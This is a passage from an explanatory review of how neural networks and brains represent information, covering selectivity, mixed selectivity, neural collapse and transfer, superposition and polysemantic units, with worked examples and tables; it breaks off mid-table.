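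The trade-off for a given task therefore depends on the representation. However, the image test was easier than the theoretical task in one respect. Cars look unlike cats and dogs, so the network could separate the facts from the rule more easily than if some of the cats and dogs had had random labels. The test also measured recall only for the exact training images, not for altered versions. Farné and colleagues did not measure the selectivity of individual units, so it is unclear whether the four-layer network stored the facts in a few units or across many.

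### Two memory systems

In an older theory, called complementary learning systems, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain handles this conflict with two separate systems. According to the theory, the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences in sparse patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex uses overlapping patterns to slowly learn what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus later replays its memories so that the neocortex can alternate between learning from new and old experiences.

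In the berry example, one large correction for the second berry more than halved the output for the first, but alternating training between the two eventually gave both the right output. A system that learned only from overlapping patterns would have to change slowly to avoid overwriting what it had already learned, and could not reliably store an event that happened only once.

Farné and colleagues describe their task as a minimal version of the same conflict, but leave open whether their analysis applies to brains. Their four-layer network did not need a second system, but it trained on rules and facts together throughout. An animal has its experiences one after another, and may need to remember a new one immediately without disturbing its other memories. The results do not show that a single network could do this.

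The networks in which Maini, Ghosal and their colleagues reserved a few units for each memorised item are closer to the two-system design.

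## Does it matter what a representation is selective for?

Whether selectivity goes with good or bad generalisation depends on whether the units respond to a single example, a particular combination of properties, a class in the training set, or a property that recurs in new inputs. A unit reserved for one memorised image is as selective as a unit can be, but it does not help with any other image. The letter units that Bowers and colleagues found were also selective, and the network that had them could recall words it had never seen.

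### Two colours and two shapes

Suppose a network's inputs are red and blue squares and circles. The network could represent them with a separate code, in which one unit signals colour and another signals shape, or with a pair code, in which each of four units is on for only one combination of colour and shape.

| Input | Separate code (colour, shape) | Pair code |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
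| Blue square | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Red circle | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Blue circle | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

Suppose a linear classifier, or readout, learns to tell red from blue using only squares. With the separate code, the two squares differ only in the colour unit, so the readout learns to depend on that unit and also classifies every circle correctly. With the pair code, the two circle units are inactive throughout training. If their weights start at zero, they stay at zero, so red and blue circles get the same score and the readout classifies them at chance.

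The pair code is better for a different task, exclusive or (XOR), in which the readout must output yes if an input is red or square but not both. With the pair code, the readout needs only a weight of 1 on the units for red circles and blue squares. With the separate code, no weights work. Let c and s be the weights for colour and shape, and θ the threshold that the weighted sum must exceed for a yes. A yes for red circles and blue squares requires c > θ and s > θ, so c + s > 2θ. A no for blue circles requires θ ≥ 0, so 2θ is at least θ and c + s must exceed θ. But a no for red squares requires c + s ≤ θ, which contradicts this.

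Both codes are selective, and the class selectivity index does not distinguish them. If the classes are the two colours, the colour unit scores 1, and so does every unit in the pair code. The unit for red squares, for example, has an average activation of 0.5 for red inputs and 0 for blue ones.

Some codes lie between the separate code and the pair code. One family describes each input by three numbers: colour (+1 or −1), shape (+1 or −1), and the product of the two multiplied by a constant k. At k = 0 this is the separate code, and at k = 1 all four inputs are equally far apart, as in the pair code. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) analysed this two-colour, two-shape setting in *How are linear representations learned?* They measured the cosine similarity between the directions that represent one property in two contexts, such as the direction from blue to red among squares and among circles.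 For these codes, the similarity is (1 − k²)/(1 + k²). The table uses their formula for transfer errors and assumes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of the three numbers. The colour readout is trained only on squares, and the XOR readout is trained on all four inputs.

| k | Similarity of colour directions | Colour errors, squares | Colour errors, circles | XOR errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
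| 0 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.3% | 9.0% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2% | 50% | 2.3% |

The code with k = 0.5 supports both tasks, though neither very well. If the noise were 0.2 instead of 0.5, its error rates on circles and XOR would both be below 1%, so the two tasks conflict severely only when noise is large.

What a network learns depends on what it has to output. In a simplified linear network, Yang and colleagues proved that the similarity at the end of training is

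(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Here νₓ is the strength of the product relative to the property itself in the inputs, and ν_y is the same ratio in the target outputs. In the example, this ratio is k². If the targets are separate labels for colour and shape, ν_y is zero and the similarity reaches 1, even if the inputs use the pair code.

Activation functions have the opposite effect, because they create conjunctions. Given the separate code as input, a unit that computes max(0, colour + shape − 1) is active only for red squares. Yang and colleagues tested this in two open models, DINOv3 for images and Gemma 4 for language. A concept's directions were less similar across contexts after the activation function than before it, and bypassing the function made linear readouts transfer better.

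### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for a neuron's response to a combination of task variables. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this from polysemanticity, in which a unit responds to several unrelated properties. A neuron whose activity is a weighted sum of colour and shape mixes them linearly, while a neuron that responds only to red squares mixes them nonlinearly. If linear mixing only rotates a code that had separate neurons for colour and shape, a colour readout trained on one shape still works on the other, and a linear readout still cannot compute the XOR of colour and shape.

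From 2013 onwards, Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi, Earl Miller and their colleagues argued that nonlinear mixing is useful because it raises the dimensionality of a population, meaning the number of independent directions along which its activity varies. The separate code has two dimensions and the pair code has three. There are 16 ways to assign yes or no to four inputs. A linear readout can produce all of them from the pair code, and all except XOR and its opposite from the separate code.

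*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* summarises measurements of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and flexible behaviour. The estimated dimensionality reached its maximum after the researchers enlarged the population by resampling the recorded neurons. It stayed below the maximum in a simulated population that had the same noise but in which each neuron responded to only one variable.

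Nonlinear mixing can also make a code more reliable. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) studies codes for inputs with K features, where each neuron responds to one combination of O feature values. For a fixed amount of activity, the squared distance between the responses to the two most similar inputs is proportional to 2O/K. With colour and shape, K is 2, so coding for pairs of values (O = 2) instead of single values (O = 1) doubles the squared distance. But coding for combinations requires more neurons. For six features with ten values each, a code for single values needs 60 neurons, while a code for complete combinations needs a million.

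Johnston and colleagues point out that the whole code can be rotated so that each input evokes a random-looking pattern across all the neurons, without changing the distances. A code can therefore have a separate direction for every combination of properties even if no single neuron is selective for any combination.

*The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) places such random patterns at one end of a range of codes. Random patterns let a linear readout learn almost any rule, but what it learns about some inputs does not carry over to others. A one-dimensional code, which keeps only what the current task requires, generalises well but lets the readout learn few other rules. Disentangled codes, which represent each variable along its own direction, allow good generalisation while preserving information about several variables.

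Linear mixing seems compatible with such generalisation in real brains. In *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits*, Qi, Dal Monte and colleagues (2025) recorded from pairs of macaques that were free to look at each other. In the amygdala and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, the direction encoding whether a monkey was looking at a face or an object was nearly perpendicular to the direction encoding how socially engaged it was (85 and 88 degrees apart, respectively). A readout for either variable still worked when the other variable took a value not used in training. Of the four regions studied, only these two had a significant share of linearly mixed neurons, and transfer got worse when the researchers removed those neurons from the analysis. Good transfer therefore does not require neurons that each respond to a single variable.

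### Learning in the prefrontal cortex

If random mixing helps a readout learn any rule and a simpler code helps it generalise, a brain might do best to start with random mixing and move towards the simpler code. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) tested this in two macaques in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*. The monkeys saw a blue or green stimulus followed by a square or a diamond. Under an XOR rule, they were rewarded after blue with square and green with diamond, but not after the other two combinations. They only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. As they learned, they increasingly looked away early on unrewarded trials.

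The researchers recorded 376 neurons from the first session onwards. They compared the neurons' selectivity with two models. In the random model, neurons respond to random mixtures of colour, shape and XOR. In the minimal model, they respond only to XOR, which is all the task requires.

At first, the neurons' selectivity was indistinguishable from the random model, and a linear readout could recover colour, shape and XOR. By the last of four stages of learning, selectivity had moved towards the minimal model. Colour, shape and the shape's width, which never mattered for the reward, had become harder to decode, but XOR was as easy to decode as before. The share of variation along the main direction of activity rose from 0.466 to 0.581.

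In this task XOR also predicts reward, so the change might partly reflect anticipation of the reward. A second experiment, with 356 neurons, avoided this problem by examining activity before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet know whether a reward was coming. The researchers also added two new colours, pink and khaki, that played the same roles as blue and green. At first, a neuron's preference between the two old colours did not predict its preference between the new ones (r = −0.15). After learning it did (r = 0.37), and a readout trained on one pair of colours worked on the other. Within each pair, the colours' roles were equally easy to decode throughout, so learning had changed how the neurons represented the roles rather than how much information they carried about them.

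The electrodes moved between sessions, so the study compared different samples of neurons rather than following individual cells. The direction of change may also depend on training. Wójcik and colleagues note that some other studies link higher dimensionality to better performance, and they suggest that a brain that must switch among conflicting tasks may keep a high-dimensional code.

They also trained artificial networks of 400 units that received colour, shape and XOR as inputs. Networks penalised for total activity developed minimal selectivity, while networks without the penalty kept random mixtures. Minimal selectivity can therefore result from saving energy as well as from pressure to generalise.

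The minimal code doesn't fit neatly with a rule that conjunctions are bad for generalisation and single variables are good, because XOR is a conjunction of colour and shape but also the only variable that matters in this task. A neuron selective for XOR helps with new stimuli that follow the same rule, but would be useless if the reward began to depend on colour alone.

### Disentanglement and new combinations

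Machine-learning researchers have tried to train networks to use separate codes. Most of this work used variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it from them. The representation is disentangled if each number controls one property, such as size or position. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can find such a representation from unlabelled data without assumptions about the data and the model. In their experiments, the random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method.

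*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) tested whether disentangled representations help with new combinations of familiar properties. One dataset contained simple shapes that varied in form, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Dividing each property into three ranges gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The easy test left one of these combinations out of training. A harder test left out every square in the right half of the image, although the networks saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

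All the networks passed the easy test and failed the harder one, however disentangled they were. The more entangled networks tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew a shape they had already seen there. Even a network that received the true value of every property as its input failed to draw squares on the right.

This result differs from the perfect transfer of the separate code because the layers that read the code are different. The linear readout had one weight for colour, which had the same effect whatever the shape. A network that draws images has several nonlinear layers after the code, and these can learn a different response to each combination. If "square" and "right" never occur together in training, nothing in training determines how those layers respond to the combination.

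Later work found similar limits. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) discusses another group's comparison of 17 learning approaches, and *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) concludes that early successes with disentangled models did not extend to harder tests. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes the relationship as still unclear and identifies interacting properties as the hard case. Rotation and shape interact, for example, because turning a square changes the picture differently from turning an ellipse.

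The support for separate codes is stronger when the readout is linear. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) studied linear readouts that are trained on some combinations of properties and must work on all of them. They also required the readouts to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on. With two colours and two shapes, the permitted sets are any three of the four combinations. They proved that, under these requirements and standard training, the representation of each input must be a sum of one component per property, and the directions for different properties must be at right angles.

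The requirement of identical probabilities is strict, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation. They found this structure only partly present in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of vision models. Models with more of it were better at recognising new combinations. The theorem concerns directions, so it gives no reason to expect a single unit for each property.

### Selectivity for the training classes

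A classifier's training rewards it for separating the classes it knows. Late in training, the last hidden layer often shows neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list its four properties:

- the activations for all examples of a class converge to the class average
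- the class averages become equally far apart, and as far apart as possible
- the output weights for each class line up with that class's average
- the network in effect picks the class with the nearest average

In a fully collapsed layer, a photograph of a black cat and one of a white cat produce the same activations, and cats are as far from dogs as they are from lorries. This collapse does no harm if the task is to name the training classes, but it removes information that a new task might need.

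Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, measured how much less well features transfer to other datasets when they separate the training classes more. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine different loss functions, eight networks for each. They then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the last hidden layer for eight other image datasets. Class separation is 1 minus the ratio of the average distance between examples of the same class to the average distance between all examples, so it is 1 if every class has collapsed to a point. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the loss functions.

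| Loss function | Class separation | ImageNet | Food | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (the usual choice) | 0.35 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 60.3 |
| Sigmoid | 0.43 | 77.9 | 73.4 | 56.1 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.64 | 77.9 | 62.0 | 36.7 |
| Squared error | 0.85 | 77.2 | 39.8 | 15.3 |

Across the nine loss functions, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy on the new tasks was −0.93. Loss functions differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature of the cosine softmax loss. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.63 to 0.77 and lowered accuracy on cars from 38.6% to 25.7%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.6%. This makes it much more likely that class separation itself, or something closely tied to it, reduces accuracy on new tasks.

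The exceptions were tasks that shared classes with ImageNet. Stronger class separation helped when the researchers trained a new classifier for the original ImageNet classes on a small set of images. Slightly stronger separation also helped on a set of cat and dog breeds, 25 of whose 37 classes are in ImageNet. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that features with stronger class separation are overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images.

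Information was lost mostly in the last few layers. When the researchers retrained the whole network on each new task, the choice of loss function made little difference. The network first trained with squared error reached 91.4% on cars, compared with 91.3% for softmax. Leavitt and Morcos tested their networks only on the classes they were trained on, so it remains unknown whether penalising the class selectivity of units would also improve transfer to new classes.

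Collapse can, however, help a network detect unfamiliar inputs. When the known classes form tight clusters, an input that belongs to none of them is more likely to fall in the gaps. Harun and colleagues compared the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The more collapsed a layer was, the better it was at detecting unfamiliar inputs (r = 0.77), but the worse it was as a basis for classifying new classes (r = −0.60). Depth may account for part of both correlations, since later layers tend to be more collapsed and more specialised in other ways. The researchers then added a part to the network that encouraged collapse, to improve detection, and they discouraged collapse in the layers before it, to improve transfer. The resulting network did well at both.

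Neural collapse is not necessary for accuracy on the training classes either. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) cites reversible networks, which generalise as well as the best alternatives even though their design largely prevents collapse. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that, in networks trained without labels, learning new classes from a few examples depends on low variation along the directions that separate those classes. Variation in other directions can remain and may be useful for another task.

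### Predicting failure on new classes

If too much compression within the training classes harms transfer, measuring that compression could show which networks will transfer badly before anyone tests them on a new task. After their experiments on small image classifiers, Chou and colleagues tried this on public models trained on ImageNet. They measured the effective number of dimensions for each class and a quantity they call utility, which approaches zero as classes collapse to points.

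Chou and colleagues examined 20 network designs, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights were always more accurate on ImageNet. For 14 designs, the two measures agreed on which set should transfer better, and in 13 of these they favoured the older weights. Chou and colleagues then compared the two sets on nine new classification tasks. The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy would have been right only 37% of the time. In RegNet_X (1.6GF), for example, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lowered accuracy on cars from 54.0% to 40.5%.

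For the 11 convolutional networks, 80 of 99 predictions were right, but for the three vision transformers only 12 of 27 were, which is no better than guessing. The measures also failed to predict accuracy on distorted images of the training classes, which ordinary test accuracy predicted best. Blur or noise leaves the classes unchanged, so a network can discard differences within a class and still recognise a blurred example.

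Low dimensionality helped generalisation in other work. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained a recurrent network to predict how a series of values continues. It generalised to a different distribution only when a bottleneck forced it to learn a low-dimensional representation. The activity of the prefrontal neurons also became lower-dimensional as the monkeys learned a rule that carried over to new colours.

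These results are compatible if generalisation depends on whether the representation keeps the dimensions the new task needs. The monkeys' new colours followed the old rule, so a code for that rule was enough. Telling car models apart requires details that a network trained to recognise cars in general does not need.

### Selectivity for edges

Units in the early layers of image classifiers often respond to something much simpler than a class, such as an edge at a particular angle, as do neurons in the visual cortex. Morcos and colleagues had suggested that selective units may harm generalisation, and in response Jumpei Ukita examined in 2018 whether this orientation selectivity helps or harms it.

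Ukita found that units in the lower layers became more selective for orientation as the networks' accuracy on new images improved during training. Networks that generalised better also had more orientation selectivity in these layers. Removing the selective units substantially reduced accuracy, partly because the later layers became worse at recognising an object after it had moved within the image.

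A unit that detects vertical edges has low class selectivity, like the grass detector in the earlier example. So many of the early feature maps that mattered most in the networks of Morcos and colleagues may have been highly selective for edges, even though they scored low on the class selectivity index.

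## Why do networks mix features within units, and does this change with size?

Some units respond to a single feature, such as vertical edges, but many respond to several unrelated ones. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a unit in an image network that responds to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies. The main explanation for such polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has units. If this is right, mixing lets a network of limited size use more features than it could with only selective units.

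### Two features in one unit

Suppose a layer has a single unit, whose output can be negative, and there are two useful features, each either present (1) or absent (0). The unit could encode the first feature and ignore the second, or it could output the first minus the second, so that 1 means only the first is present and −1 means only the second is. The next layer can separate the two with a ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. One ReLU unit passes on the positive values, and another, with a weight of −1, passes on the negative ones. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they cancel out.

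*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* compares the average squared error from using a unit for one feature with the error from sharing it between two. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, ignoring the second feature gives an error of p, while sharing the unit gives 2p². With p = 0.1, the errors are 0.1 and 0.02. Sharing gives the smaller error whenever p is below one half.

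The ReLU is essential because the best linear readout of this unit explains only half of the variance in either feature, however rare the features are. Many of the experiments described earlier used linear readouts, which can fail to recover a feature even when it is present in the layer.

### Five features in two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training finds such schemes. They worked mainly at the AI company Anthropic, and trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer units and then reconstruct it:

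x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying x by W adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by the feature's value. Multiplying the result by Wᵀ then reads every feature back out. The offsets b are also learned. The loss is the squared error, with more weight on more important features.

With five features and two units, how often the features were active determined which ones the network stored and how it arranged them. When they were always active, the network stored the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

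Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If the features are labelled A to E in order around the pentagon, and only A is active, with a value of 1, the readouts are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The last four are interference. The ReLU removes the two negative ones, and an offset of −0.31 removes the other two but also cuts A's readout to 0.69. Lengthening all the vectors by about 20% and setting the offset to −0.45 restores A's readout to 1. The table shows what this network would output.

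| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A at half strength | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows the worst failure, because the output contains B, which is absent, and misses both features that are present. Such errors are rare only if features are seldom active together. If each of the five features is active in 10% of inputs, two or more are active together in 8% of inputs. That share rises to 26% if each feature is active in 20% of inputs, and to 81% if each is active in 50%.

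### More room in larger layers

Features can interfere with each other much less in a larger layer. Two random directions in a layer of m units typically overlap by about 1/√m, which is 0.016 for 4,096 units. The number of directions that fit without any two overlapping by more than a small fixed amount grows exponentially with m.

Small overlaps still add up when many features are active at once. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) studied the same formula for features that are either on or off. They proved that, with suitable directions, the formula can correctly identify every combination of up to roughly √m active features, where m is the number of units. If the features are active at random, it almost always succeeds with up to roughly m/log n of them, where n is the total number of features. With 10,000 units and a million features,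 these limits are about 100 and 700, ignoring constant factors.

The toy model assumes that a layer's activity is a sum of feature directions. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, found some support for this in a vision transformer. The sum of its activations for an elephant and for a pink ball was close to its activations for a picture of both. This is evidence that features add, but it does not show that the network has more features than units. The toy model also simplifies by giving each feature a single direction, since some quantities in language models vary along curves or need several dimensions.

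### Which features get a dimension of their own?

A feature can have a dimension to itself, share one, or not be represented at all. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measured this by the fraction of a dimension that each feature uses, which they call its capacity:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the pentagon, each feature has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 0.4, so the five features together use exactly the two available dimensions. The total capacity cannot exceed the number of units.

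To minimise the loss, a network should give any extra capacity to the feature for which it reduces the loss most. Scherlis and colleagues solved this problem exactly for a small network whose units square their inputs. A feature of importance v gets a full dimension if v is above a cut-off λ, and nothing if v is below 2λ/(k − 1). If v is between these values, the feature shares dimensions with other features. Here k is the feature's kurtosis, which is high if most of the feature's variation comes from rare, large values. If a feature is +c or −c with probability p/2 each, and otherwise zero, k is 1/p.

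Suppose every feature is active in 10% of inputs, so k is 10. Features with importance between 0.22λ and λ then share dimensions, and one with importance λ/2 gets 0.36 of a dimension. If the features are active in only 1% of inputs, the range extends down to 0.02λ. If they are active in a third of inputs or more, k is at most 3 and no features share dimensions.

The cut-off λ depends on the layer's size, because the capacities must add up to the number of units. Adding units lowers λ, so some features that shared a dimension get one of their own, while others that the network had not represented start to share dimensions. A larger network can therefore have both more dedicated dimensions and more features in superposition.

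A feature can have its own dimension without having its own unit. In the linear mixing of colour and shape described earlier, for example, each unit can respond to both features even though their directions are perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues argue that activation functions encourage features to line up with units, because these functions act on each unit separately. There is no reason to expect this alignment in layers without activation functions.

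### Mixing by accident

Units can also mix features when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) traced this to the random weights at the start of training. If two features happen to start with their strongest connection to the same unit, training can strengthen both connections instead of moving one feature to a free unit. Noise and penalties that favour sparse activity can preserve this overlap. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues proved that random starting weights make a constant fraction of features collide in this way, even if there are more units than features.

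Such collisions could be common. If 1,000 features each started out attached to a randomly chosen unit out of 2,000, about 39% of the features would share a unit with at least one other.

Lecomte and colleagues proved their result for simplified networks and also observed the effect in trained ones. A polysemantic unit is therefore not evidence that a network has too few units. This matters when trying to make a network more selective, because separating features that share a unit by accident might cause no loss, whereas separating features that share dimensions for lack of room would force the network to drop some.

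### Superposition and performance

If superposition lets a network represent more features, it should also improve the network's predictions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this in a network much like the one Elhage and colleagues used, with up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. They varied the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights. With strong decay, the network represented only the most common features. Reversing the decay, so that training pushed the length of every feature's vector towards 1, produced strong superposition.

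With weak superposition, the loss came mainly from features the network did not represent, so the benefit of extra width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the network represented almost every feature, and the loss came mainly from interference between them. The squared overlap between feature directions is about 1/m, where m is the width, and the loss fell at the same rate, so doubling the width roughly halved the loss. This held for a wide range of feature frequencies. At a given width, networks with strong superposition also had lower losses. The researchers drew new data at every training step, so these losses measure performance on new inputs from the same distribution.

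They then examined four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. A language model's output layer has a direction for each token in its vocabulary, and there are usually more than ten times as many tokens as dimensions. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. Random directions would show the same pattern, so this alone says little about what training did. To compare the models' performance, Liu and colleagues fitted the loss with

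loss = C/mᵃ + constant

where the constant covers the part that does not depend on model size. The fitted value of a was 0.91, close to the 1 that the toy model predicts. At that rate, doubling the width removes 47% of the part of the loss that depends on size.

The match is suggestive, but wider language models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that greater depth may reduce the loss at a similar rate. They varied superposition at a fixed width only in the toy model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that the mechanism behind the scaling of real language models has not yet been established.

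Superposition helps a network handle new inputs only if the overlapping directions represent features that recur. In 2023, Tom Henighan and colleagues at Anthropic trained similar toy networks on data sets of different sizes. The networks stored individual examples in superposition when they had few to train on, and features when they had many. At intermediate sizes, the error on new inputs rose before falling again, a pattern known as double descent.

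### Units that recur across models

Measuring how mixing changes with size is difficult in real networks because their features are unknown. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, approached the problem indirectly by looking for units that recur in separately trained models. Two models are unlikely to mix the same unrelated features in the same proportions, so units from different models that respond alike probably respond to the same feature of the data.

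The researchers ran the same inputs through two models of similar size and correlated the activations of every unit in one model with those of every unit in the other. They kept a pair only if each unit was the other's best match, and they call these units Rosetta neurons. For language models, they used about 10 million tokens. Since models split text into tokens differently, they compared activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models shared. For vision models, they matched an image generator with a model that analyses images, using 50,000 generated pictures.

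The language models came from four families and had up to about 30 billion weights, or 2 million units. The vision models had up to about 5 billion weights. In both cases, the number of matched units grew as a power of the total number of units, with an exponent of about 0.5 to 0.7. Ten times as many units therefore gave about 3 to 5 times as many matches, and the share of units with a match fell by between a half and two thirds. The trend was the same for units that recurred in three families.

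The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so some pairs could match by chance, and larger models offer more candidates. To check this, Dravid and colleagues compared untrained networks and found very few matches. They also shuffled the text or image positions in one of two trained models, so that the responses compared were to different inputs, and only about 20 to 100 matches remained. In neither case did the number of matches grow consistently with model size. These controls are good evidence that the trend comes from what the models learned. The exact exponents are less certain because each curve is based on only three to six model sizes.

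The DINOv3 vision models were the one family that did not follow the trend. Their number of matched units did not grow steadily with size, although it did in the earlier DINOv2. DINOv3's training includes extra constraints on the middle layers, which Dravid and colleagues suspect changed how the units organise features.

### Why the share shrinks

To explain these results, Dravid and colleagues extended the capacity argument. They ranked features by importance and assumed that the importance of the feature at rank r is proportional to 1/r^β, with β greater than 1. For each feature, they took the unit that represents it most cleanly and defined its isolation, s, as the variance in that unit's activation due to the feature, divided by the variance due to everything else. A network with N units then maximises

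Σ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making an already clean feature cleaner brings less and less benefit. The best solution is

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cut-off r₀, and zero for all the others.

Suppose β is 2, κ is 1, and two models' units match only if their isolation is at least 3. With 10,000 units, r₀ is about 100 and about 50 features pass this test. With a million units, r₀ is about 1,000 and about 500 pass. The number of matched units grows tenfold, but their share falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. Their average isolation also increases about tenfold, because the most important features keep becoming more isolated while less important ones start to qualify. In this model, features are assumed to always outnumber units, so most of the other units have to carry mixtures.

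In general, the number of matched units grows as N^(1/β), so the observed exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2. Dravid and colleagues did not measure β separately, so the exponents are not a test of the model. Their simulation followed the predicted pattern, but they had built the predicted isolation into its artificial units. It therefore confirmed that the matching method can detect the pattern, but did not show that real networks follow it. The prediction that matched units become more selective while the rest stay mixed is a better test.

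### Selectivity in larger models

For language models, the researchers compared each unit's output weights with the direction of every token in the vocabulary. They then calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarities, which is high if a unit strongly affects only a few tokens. The average for matched units increased with model size in all three families they tested, while the average for unmatched units stayed near zero.

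For vision models, they showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated each unit, with maps of where in each image the unit responded. They asked whether a single visual feature explained all 20. In larger models, GPT-5.4 judged more of the matched units to be monosemantic and fewer of the unmatched ones. To check these judgements, they had GPT-5.4 predict which of 10 new images would activate a unit. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

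Neither measure fully tests selectivity. The language-model measure is based on a unit's effect on the output, not the inputs that activate it. The vision-model measure relies on the images that activate a unit most, which made Gale and colleagues' butterfly unit look far more selective than it was. The same bias would affect matched and unmatched units, so the growing gap between them is more convincing than either group's score. But the gap does not mean that the average unit becomes more selective, because matched units make up a shrinking share of the total.

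Larger models generally predict better and their matched units are more selective, but extra capacity could produce both, so this does not show that selectivity improves prediction. Dravid and colleagues analysed already trained models and did not train any to be more or less selective. To separate the effect of selectivity from that of capacity, researchers would have to vary selectivity among models of the same size, as Leavitt and Morcos did with small image classifiers.

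### Finding JavaScript with one unit

In larger Pythia language models, the passages that most strongly activated matched units came more often from specialised text (computer code and mathematics) and less often from general prose or conversation. All the models had trained on the same mixture and amount of text, so the shift was not due to the larger ones seeing more code.

Dravid and colleagues tested whether one of these units could select JavaScript training data from a collection of code in six programming languages. The collection contained about 58,000 JavaScript functions, which made up 6% of its tokens. Using other text, they first chose a matched unit in Pythia-6.9B. They then ranked all the functions in the collection by how strongly they activated that unit, and took the top ones until they had as much text as the JavaScript portion. They trained GPT2-1.5B, an older model that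 had seen little code, on the selected functions and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript. For comparison, they selected the same amount of code at random, by an unmatched unit that also seemed to respond to JavaScript, and by the correct labels.

| Training data selected by | F1 score | Perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random choice | 0.06 | 3.59 |
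| Unmatched unit | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Matched unit | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| Correct labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The F1 score combines the share of selected functions that were JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions that the method found. The matched unit did almost as well as the correct labels, while the unmatched one often selected functions in PHP, another language for web programming.

This was a stricter test than looking at top images because it assessed the unit's ranking of the whole collection. But it compared only one matched unit with one unmatched unit, so it doesn't show how well matched units do in general. It also doesn't show that Pythia-6.9B relies on the unit to predict JavaScript, since the researchers did not remove the unit to see whether the model's predictions got worse.

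## Can information be spread out at one level and concentrated at another?

Most units in large models seem to respond to mixtures of variables, but a layer made entirely of such units can still represent each variable separately. For example, suppose that x and y are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that unit A's activation is x + y and unit B's is x − y. Adding the two activations gives 2x, and subtracting B's from A's gives 2y.

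| x | y | A = x + y | B = x − y | ½(A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
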